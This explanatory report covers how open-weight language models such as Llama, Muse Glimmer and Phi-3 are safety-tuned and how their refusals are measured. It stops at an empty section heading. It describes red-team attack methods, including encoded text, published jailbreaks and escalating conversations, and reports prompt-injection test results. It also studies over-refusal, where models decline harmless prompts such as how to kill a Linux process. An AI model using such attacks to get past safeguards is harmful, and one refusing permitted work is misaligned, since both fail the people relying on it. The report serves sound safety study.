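# Safety tuning and refusal in open-weight language models of different sizes

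## How language models are trained to refuse, and how refusal is measured

Safety tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. A model that has learned only to follow instructions will often follow harmful ones too. Developers such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba safety-tune their models before release, but the amount of tuning varies widely. Their choices matter most when they publish a model's weights, and many of the models that people download and run on their own machines are small.

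### Open weights and small models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the text it produces. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Small models have up to about 9 billion parameters, though researchers have no agreed limit. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the range at 100 million to 5 billion.

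On a hosted service, the model's own refusals are one safeguard among several. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that one failure does less damage. For example, one filter can block a prompt before it reaches the model, and another can block the answer before it reaches the user.

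Most of this protection is lost once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can switch off any filter that comes with the download, that the developer generally cannot monitor use, and that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after a bad update in April 2025, but it cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues note a further problem for small models, which is that phones and similar devices often lack the computing power to run a strong content filter alongside them. Developers of open-weight models therefore rely mainly on the refusals they trained into the weights.

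A user can remove any safeguard, including refusal, with enough further training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified for this purpose. Safety tuning therefore affects how a model behaves when run as downloaded but does little to stop someone willing to retrain it.

### From pretraining to refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Nothing in next-token prediction favours declining a request. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, and Casper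 and colleagues find in the literature that removing whole scientific fields can make a lasting difference to what a model knows. They find that filtering works less well for simpler tendencies, including the refusal of harmful requests, so those have to come from later training.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on prompts paired with the desired answers. For safety, the prompt is a harmful request and the answer is a refusal. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

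$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

For one example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model $\pi_\theta$ gives to the desired answer $y$ for a prompt $x$, and the formula averages it over the $n$ examples in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Lowering the loss makes the desired answers more probable.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many safety examples this training needs. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public dataset, used GPT-3.5-turbo to turn them into instructions, and had the same model write safe answers, most of them refusals. One example pairs a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house with an apology, a reference to the law and an offer of help with something legal. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000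 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the mixture. Without safety pairs, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 pairs, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially, with no visible loss on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 pairs, the model overreacted to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

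The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on harmful commands did. Bianchi and colleagues did not establish whether a larger model needs more or fewer safety examples than a smaller one.

**The reward model and RLHF.** SFT contains only answers to imitate and none to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the missing half. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer fits a second network, the reward model, to their choices:

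$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$, and the loss is small when that probability is high. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model gives each answer a single number. It therefore scores refusals and helpful answers on the same scale, and which of them scores higher depends on what the annotators preferred.

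The developer then trains the language model to earn a high score without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Under this objective, training maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were improbable under the starting model. A large $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty matters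 because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on.

Training a model too hard to raise an imperfect reward score leads to what Lambert calls over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. He lists needless refusals among its signs. For example, some chat models in 2023 declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert attributes such refusals to the data guidelines that developers chose and to deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), rather than to RLHF itself.

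**Direct preference optimisation.** RLHF requires a separate reward model and a steady supply of fresh answers during training, which makes it expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both requirements. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Turning this around expresses the reward through the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The term cancels when the two answers belong to the same prompt. With $g(y) = \log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for the logarithm of the ratio, the loss is

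$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

The method measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since the start of training, subtracts the same measure for the rejected answer, and trains the model to increase the difference. If the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a burglary guide, training makes the refusal more probable relative to the guide. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the method could be used on small models from the beginning.

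**Red teaming and adversarial training.** All these methods need prompts on which the model might fail. Red teaming is the deliberate search for such prompts, by people or programs. Bianchi and colleagues reused a dataset from one such exercise, in which Anthropic hired workers to draw harmful answers out of a model and score each conversation for harm from 0 to 4. Red-team prompts can be used for testing or training, but once a model has been trained on a prompt, that prompt no longer shows how the model handles new ones.

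Adversarial training makes the search for attack prompts part of the training process. Wang and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning on pairs of malicious prompts and safe responses, so it can use the ordinary SFT loss. It differs from ordinary SFT in the source of the prompts. The developer finds prompts that defeat the current model, pairs them with safe answers, trains on the pairs, and then attacks the new version. Each round needs a new search because the previous round's prompts may no longer work.

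**Distillation.** Developers of small models often have a stronger model at hand to learn from. In its plainest form, distillation is SFT on answers that the larger "teacher" wrote. A newer form, on-policy distillation, has the small "student" write the answers and uses the teacher to correct them token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

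One form of distillation compares the student's next-token probabilities with those of the teacher $\pi_T$ at every position $t$ in the student's answer, and adds up the divergences. According to Lambert, several leading open-weight developers now finish their training this way, using multiple specialised teachers for one student.

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn its refusals too. Bianchi and colleagues observed that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals without anyone planning it. A training set made up only of mathematics problems has no refusals to copy, and it may weaken those the student model already had. Lambert reports experiments from 2026 in which how much a model forgot of earlier tasks correlated closely with how far fine-tuning had moved it from its starting point. SFT moved models further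 than reinforcement learning did. Refusal may not fade by the same rule, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to bring out harmful behaviour.

### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Four measures recur in the research on refusal.

- The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that a model declines to answer. It means nothing without the set: 95% is good for burglary requests and useless for soup recipes.
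- The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, or P(refusal | harmless prompt). Some papers call it over-refusal.
- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer, or P(harmful answer | harmful prompt). Meta's name for its version is the violation rate.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the harmful compliance rate under one named kind of prompt, which may be a plain direct request or an elaborate disguise.

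An ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The International AI Safety Report cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would produce that figure.

The rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely. OpenAI aims to train models to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help within safe limits. A model trained this way may refuse less often without becoming more dangerous, but it would seem less safe if judged by its refusal rate alone.

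Measuring refusal requires a person or a program to label each answer. The crudest method is to check the opening words. For one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted replies that began with "No" or "I am sorry". This method misses polite evasions, and it wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it apologizes but then gives the instructions anyway. A trained classifier evaluates the whole answer. The one that Wang and colleagues used, from the HarmBench test suite, is a 13-billion-parameter language model that outputs 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. A third option is to use a general-purpose model as a judge. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gave their judges the prompt, the answer, and definitions of refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and allowed them to return only one of those three labels.

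Judges detect refusals much more reliably than harm. In Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison of two judges, false refusal rates correlated almost perfectly (0.990), but harmful compliance rates correlated poorly (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12% on the same answers. Most disagreements involved partial help or help with disclaimers. One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These figures cannot both be right if the judges differed in all 50 cases, so the review does little to show which judge to trust.

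### Three invented models

Suppose a tester gives three models the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Any coherent answer to a harmful prompt counts as harmful.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 95 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Incoherent answers to harmful prompts | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 40 | 3 | 3 |

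A has the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts, followed by B, with C far lower. A also does best on harmful compliance, where B and C tie at 10%. But A does worst on false refusals, with a rate of 40% against 3%. A model that rarely makes one kind of error may still often make the other, and Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates across 21 real open-weight models.

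Averaging the two error rates is not enough to choose between the models, because the right weights depend on who sends the prompts. If 1 in 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, model A would give 5 harmful answers and refuse 3,960 harmless requests, while model B would give 10 harmful answers and refuse 297 harmless requests. Whether five fewer harmful answers are worth 3,663 more needless refusals depends on how bad the harmful answers are. Chance alone could also produce the gap of five harmful answers, since on 100 harmful prompts the gap is five percentage points and its standard error is nearly four.

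B and C have the same harmful compliance rate and the same false refusal rate, but they behave very differently. C failed to refuse 40 harmful prompts, and on 30 of those it could not write a usable answer. Wang and colleagues warn that automated evaluation can also misjudge real small models, whose output may be repetitive or garbled. The three labels that Al Hasan and Biswas gave their judges do not cover such answers, and a test that counts every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would put C at 40% instead of 10%. A larger version of C that refused just as often but wrote better could reach 40% under either method, so its measured safety would be worse even though its refusals had not changed.

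## Meta's Llama: more safety data for the smaller model

Meta has published two experiments on how much safety data its Llama models need. In 2023 it varied the amount of safety data for Llama 2 while holding the amount of helpfulness data constant. In 2024 it tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data on two sizes of Llama 3, and the smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one. Meta now adjusts the safety data to the size of the model. Llama models of different sizes may therefore also differ in their safety tuning, which complicates any comparison between them.

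### How Meta safety-tuned Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta released the chat versions, Llama 2-Chat, at every size except 34B, which it delayed because it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently.

Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data, so the models needed a lot of safety tuning. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents it checked as likely to be toxic. Touvron and colleagues say they left such text in because a model that has seen hate speech is more useful for detecting it, and because they observed that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

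The first stage was SFT. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw an unsafe answer, then wrote a safe answer to each. Meta gave them a list of risky topics, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice, and a list of ways to ask, such as role play, false premises and misspelling. Meta told them to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information where possible, rather than only refuse. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched entirely to RLHF.

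Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for RLHF, counting helpfulness and safety together. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote a risky prompt and chose the safer of two answers. In 18% of these pairs, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not. In the remaining 82%, both answers were safe (47%) or both were unsafe (35%).

Meta trained two reward models on these comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model had trouble learning both. Clear bomb-making instructions, for example, are helpful but unsafe, and a single score can't represent both facts. Each reward model did best on its own kind of data. On safety pairs, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness pairs, the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. These rates are modest, since guessing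 would give 50%, but many of the pairs were close calls. On safety pairs where the annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which of the two scores counted:

$$R_c(g\mid p)=\begin{cases}R_s(g\mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has a safety tag, or } R_s(g\mid p)<0.15\\[4pt] R_h(g\mid p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

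Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is the model's answer, and $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1. Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. For a tagged prompt, such as a request for a burglary guide, only the safety score counts, so a refusal scores higher than an excellent guide. The helpfulness score counts for untagged prompts, so refusing to give a soup recipe scores low.

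The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch dangerous answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The rule could also cause some false refusals. If a harmless prompt is tagged because it sounds risky, the reward no longer includes helpfulness, so the model gets no credit for answering.

Meta used the reward models for rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers to a prompt and the developer fine-tunes on the one the reward model scores highest. In later rounds, Meta followed this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to increase the combined reward minus the divergence penalty from the RLHF objective.

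Meta treated the model sizes differently in both rejection sampling and PPO. Only the 70B model generated answers for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B model's best answers, a form of distillation. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this distillation to future work. In PPO, Meta set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and to 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models, which held the two smaller models closer to their starting point.

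The last technique was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, collected the safer answer, and then fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the sentence. A version with an answer template for each type of risk raised the safety scores further. But the method also caused more false refusals on harmless prompts, and made answers vaguer on risky prompts that the model already handled well. Meta therefore applied it only to risky prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

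More than 350 people took part in red teaming, and Meta trained its models on what they found. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7B model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

### Raising the amount of safety data

To measure the effect of safety data, Touvron and colleagues trained six variants of Llama 2. Each variant got the same helpfulness data, about 0.9 million samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. At 100%, safety data made up about a tenth of the mixture. Touvron and colleagues used their SFT procedure, fine-tuning the pretrained model for two epochs (passes through the data), although they present the experiment as a test of the RLHF stage. They then scored each variant's answers with the two reward models.

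As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. Their disappearance matters more than the higher average, because a model that is safe on most prompts can still do harm on the few where it fails. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suggest this was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. If that is right, a developer with much less helpfulness data could not count on adding this much safety data without making the model less helpful.

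False refusals increased with the amount of safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to detect them and measured the rate on two sets of harmless prompts. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate was about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on a set of 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are not, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. When asked about "sex in a pan", a dessert, the models trained on more safety data gave more cautious answers.

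These results fit those of Bianchi and colleagues, whose model became overcautious when safety pairs made up about 9% of its training mixture. Llama 2 had a similar share of safety data and almost never refused an ordinary prompt, but it was also overcautious on the borderline set. That set is the right comparison because Bianchi and colleagues had picked prompts that resemble harmful ones. A false refusal rate measured on everyday prompts can therefore miss most of a model's overcaution.

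The experiment has two limits. Reward models scored the variants, and although Meta found that these scores tracked human ratings well, an average reward does not convert into a refusal or violation rate. The six variants differed only in their data, so the experiment also could not show whether a 7B model needs as much safety data as a 70B model.

### Llama 2's results at each size

The main safety test of the finished models used about 2,000 adversarial prompts, a third of them conversations with several turns. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if the majority gave it a 1 or a 2. Touvron and colleagues report low violation rates at all four sizes, with no clear advantage for the largest. All the models they tested did worse in longer conversations than on single prompts. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations on unqualified advice than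 on crime or hate, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

The 34B Llama 2-Chat model had a violation rate of 4.45%, close to the 3.88% of Falcon, an open-weight model from another developer. With about 2,000 prompts, chance could explain a gap of this size. Falcon tended to write one or two sentences, which left little room for anything unsafe, and many of its answers got a 3, the rating for a safe answer that does not help. Llama 2-Chat had a much higher average rating.

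Touvron and colleagues also ran two automatic benchmarks on every model size, before and after fine-tuning. ToxiGen measures the percentage of toxic outputs, and TruthfulQA measures the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Size | ToxiGen, base model | ToxiGen, chat model | TruthfulQA, base model | TruthfulQA, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 | 33.29 | 57.04 |
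| 13B | 26.10 | 0.00 | 41.86 | 62.18 |
| 34B | 21.19 | 0.02 | 43.45 | 67.20 |
| 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 | 50.18 | 64.14 |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output at every size, including the smallest. The remaining differences, one or two hundredths of a percentage point, are too small to rank the models. Truthfulness mostly increased with size, but it depends heavily on knowledge, so it is a poor guide to refusal. Neither the toxicity benchmark nor the truthfulness benchmark tests whether a model declines a harmful request.

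Some of the 7B and 13B models' good behaviour may have come from the 70B model, because they had learned from answers it wrote. These results therefore don't show that size makes no difference to safety. Meta also helped Llama 2-Chat in the human evaluations by giving it a system prompt that told it to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Someone who runs the downloaded model without that prompt may see more violations.

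### Llama 3: the 8B model against the 70B model

Meta's Llama Team tested the effect of size more directly in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Since Llama 2, Meta had started filtering websites with unsafe content out of the pretraining data and had replaced PPO with DPO, which it considered more stable and easier to scale. It ran six rounds of data collection, SFT and DPO.

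Meta also tried to reduce false refusals. Alongside adversarial prompts, it collected borderline prompts that resemble them and trained the model to answer these helpfully. One borderline prompt in its tests was a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. The tests had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Meta measured the violation rate on adversarial prompts and the false refusal rate on borderline ones. This false refusal rate is not comparable with Llama 2's 0.05%, which was measured on ordinary prompts.

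To study the effect of size, Meta fine-tuned the 8B and 70B models on a series of SFT mixtures with different balances of safety and helpfulness data. It then plotted each resulting model's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The points for each size show which combinations of the two rates Meta could reach by changing the data.

The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. Its two error rates were also harder to balance, because the 70B model achieved better combinations of them.

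A hypothetical example shows how these findings differ. Suppose the 70B model reaches a violation rate of 5% when safety data makes up 5% of the mixture, and it then refuses 10% of borderline prompts. The 8B model needs 10% safety data to reach the same violation rate, and it then refuses 20% of borderline prompts. With 900,000 helpfulness examples, the developer can bring the 8B model's violation rate down to 5% by increasing the number of safety examples from about 47,000 to 100,000. The 8B model would still falsely refuse more prompts than the 70B model, and using a smaller share of safety data to reduce those refusals would raise its violation rate again.

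Meta's explanation is that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A model that can tell a request about stealing a car from one about stealing the spotlight can refuse the first and answer the second. If a model cannot make that distinction, more safety data makes it refuse both more often, so violations fall but false refusals rise.

Other results from Meta are consistent with this. In the Llama 2 work, larger reward models agreed with the annotators more often than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. Reward models are used partly to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

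Another possible explanation is that small models need more practice at any specific skill. When Meta added training problems from two mathematics benchmarks near the end of pretraining, the 8B model's scores on those benchmarks improved by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model's barely changed. Refusal could work the same way. But if lack of practice were the only cause, enough safety data should give the 8B model as good a balance as the 70B model, and in the mixtures that Meta tried the balance stayed worse. This favours Meta's explanation, though Meta did not test the two against each other. Such a test could check whether the 8B model's extra refusals are mainly of the prompts that most resemble harmful ones.

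### What a comparison of two sizes can show

The comparison is strong because the two models belong to the same family, and Meta varied the data for both and judged them by the same two measures. Comparing an 8B model from one developer with a 70B model from another would mix the effect of size with every other difference in their training. Meta's comparison also partly answers the question about size that Bianchi and colleagues left open.

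Meta's results show that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model, but two sizes are too few to show how the required share changes with size. The results fit either a steady fall as models grow or a sharp drop somewhere between 8B and 70B, so they can't be used to calculate what a 1B model needs. Meta also does not state how much larger the 8B model's share had to be. Each mixture has only one data point, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from ordinary variation between training runs. Outsiders cannot check the results on the same prompts because the benchmarks are internal to Meta.

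A developer can raise the share of safety data by adding more of it or by removing helpfulness data, and these may have different effects. In its other experiments, Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity. Safety training in English also did not transfer readily to other languages, and some needed much more data of their own.

Meta acted on the finding by giving each size its own mixture of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples in the DPO stage, where size again affected what the models learned. This is good engineering, but it makes the released models harder to compare. If the 8B and 70B models refuse equally often, the extra safety data Meta gave the 8B model may have made up for its size. That extra data may also be the cause if the 8B model refuses more often. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to train several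 sizes on the same mixture, then repeat this for several mixtures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that the larger model did worse when Meta tested whether models with access to a code interpreter would run malicious code. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of the malicious prompts and the 70B model with 3.8%. "Larger models are safer" is therefore too broad a conclusion to draw from Llama 3, though this result does not contradict the data-mixture experiment, which involved different sizes and a different kind of test. Most of the final violation and false refusal rates that Meta published are for the 405B model, so they provide little evidence about how the 8B model turned out. Outside audits have since measured Llama's false refusals.

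### Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B

Later in 2024, Meta added smaller 1B and 3B models to the family with Llama 3.2. It made them partly by pruning, or removing parts of a larger network, and then used distillation to recover some of the lost performance. According to Meta's description, as reproduced by NVIDIA, pretraining used up to 9 trillion tokens. At each position in the text, the small models learned from the next-token scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as well as from the text itself.

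This distillation took place during pretraining. It may make a small model better at recognising a harmful request, but it does not teach the model to refuse one. Meta used post-training for that, with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, similar to the recipe for Llama 3.1. A copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct* describes the goal as aligning the model with human preferences for helpfulness and safety. It calls the preference stage RLHF, although Meta lists DPO as the method.

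If the trend from 70B to 8B continued, the 1B model would need the largest share of safety data and have the most trouble with borderline prompts. This is a guess, because the Llama 3 experiment tested nothing smaller than 8B. Independent researchers have measured attack success rates for Llama 3.2 in a comparison of 59 small models.

Meta also offers a separate safeguard, Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. The original version is a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, eight times the size of the smallest model it might protect. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, Meta built a smaller version from Llama 3.2 1B and trained it to recognise 13 categories of hazard, including violent crime and sex-related crime. Meta also describes a pruned guard with 12 layers and 1.12 billion parameters, which it trained with the 8B guard as the teacher.

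Meta quantised the chat models themselves for use on phones, storing each weight with fewer bits. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the compressed 1B and 3B models as functionally equivalent to the originals and fully compatible with Llama Guard 3. A 1B guard model makes filtering on a phone more realistic, but adding it to a 1B chat model still roughly doubles the number of parameters to store.

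The filter also increases false refusals. Meta measured this on English prompts, using the 8B guard with the 405B chat model. The percentages are changes relative to the chat model alone.

| What Llama Guard 3 checks | Change in violation rate | Change in false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

If the chat model alone refused 5% of the borderline prompts, checking both prompts and answers would raise this to about 10%. Checking only the answers removes almost as many violations as checking only the prompts and causes far fewer needless refusals, probably because a borderline prompt looks suspicious while a harmless answer to it usually does not. The guard was less effective in every other language Meta tested. With both checks on, violations fell by 48% in Italian and 51% in Thai. These figures do not apply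 to the 1B guard, or to a small chat model that makes different mistakes.

### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta released an open-weight model under a different name, Muse Glimmer, in a single size of 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a more capable model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model for agents that run on the user's own machine and do work such as coding and document analysis. It is too large to count as a small model in this report, but Meta compressed it to about 4 bits per weight to fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

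Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists three kinds of safety training. The first is supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, including handling permissions and resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The second is reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests. The third is training on synthetic data, which teaches the model to recognise sensitive information and share as little of it as possible. The card does not give the amount of safety data or its share of the training mixture.

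The published safety scores reflect the focus on agents. In a prompt injection test, attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In a privacy test, Muse Glimmer's violation score was 26.4, compared with 12.1 for Gemma and 53.4 for Qwen. Neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request from its user. Meta says it evaluated such refusals, but the card has no refusal rate, violation rate for harmful requests or false refusal rate.

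Meta's tests of common uses, such as chatbots, also covered systems in which filters checked the prompts and the answers. Meta strongly recommends that users of the downloaded model add guardrails. Meta tested the compressed versions on 15 common benchmarks and found an average accuracy loss of 0.2% for the larger one and 1.0% for the smaller one. A change in how often the model refuses could go unnoticed in these averages.

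Muse Glimmer comes in only one size, so researchers cannot use it alone to test whether the Llama 3 finding still holds under Meta's newer training methods. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta also plans to release open weights for Muse Spark 1.2. Outside researchers could then give both models the same harmful and borderline prompts, but they would again be unable to separate the effect of size from the effect of differences in training.

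## Microsoft's Phi: repeated rounds of red teaming and retraining

Microsoft safety-tunes its Phi models by repeatedly having a red team attack a trained model, then training it again on data aimed at the weaknesses the team found. Meta also trained Llama 2 on its red team's findings, but Microsoft built its whole method around this cycle and published safety results for three sizes of one family. In those results, safety training greatly reduced harmful answers, while model size had little consistent effect on them. There is much less evidence on how the models handle attacks the red team did not try.

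### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft released the Phi-3 family in April 2024, with 3.8 billion parameters in Phi-3-mini, 7 billion in Phi-3-small and 14 billion in Phi-3-medium. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how Microsoft tuned all three with what they call a "break-fix" cycle:

1. The safety team assembles a dataset of harmful requests and safe answers.
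2. It trains the model on this data, mixed with ordinary preference data, in both the SFT and the DPO stage.
3. It runs safety and quality benchmarks and picks the best versions as release candidates.
4. A separate red team attacks the candidates.
5. The safety team uses the benchmark results and the red team's report to identify weaknesses, which determine what goes into the next dataset.

The second and third steps also form a smaller loop. The safety team trained several versions on different selections of the data and compared their scores before passing any to the red team.

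The first datasets were public and included Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, as well as BeaverTails, a similar collection focused on safety. Microsoft had GPT-4 write new answers for some of this data. It also turned questions into instructions, as Bianchi and colleagues had done. For risks that the red team reported, Microsoft wrote its own data and used it for SFT or DPO, depending on which worked better. If the red team had obtained a phishing email, for example, the safety team could add similar requests with safe answers to the SFT data, or pair a refusal with such an email for DPO.

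The attackers came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that worked independently of the people doing the safety training. They played a "low-skilled adversary", who simply asks for harmful content, and an "intermediate adversary", who tries to get around the model's training with encoded text, published jailbreaks or a conversation that escalates gradually. In both roles, they used single prompts and longer conversations. The topics included phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence. The team automated much of the work with PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit that used GPT-4 as the attacker in some conversations, and checked the automatic scores by hand.

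Haider and colleagues mention "multiple" rounds but do not say how many, or how much safety data they used. Readers therefore cannot repeat the cycle exactly or work out what it cost from their account.

### Before and after

To measure the effect, Microsoft tested Phi-3 models from before and after several rounds of the cycle on prompts that the red team had used. The amount of harmful content fell by 75% on average across the harm categories. For example, if 40 of 100 such prompts had drawn a harmful answer at first, about 10 would still do so at the end. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the red team wrote these prompts to make the model fail.

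Haider and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds were necessary because a single round of fine-tuning would have dealt with fewer risks. This is plausible, since the later datasets covered weaknesses unknown at the start. But the 75% figure compares models without safety tuning to models with all of it. Microsoft published no scores for the rounds in between, so the first round may have produced most of the improvement. It also didn't report a comparison with a model trained once on the same total amount of safety data, or the rate of false refusals before and after tuning, which could have risen while harmful answers fell.

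### Results at three sizes

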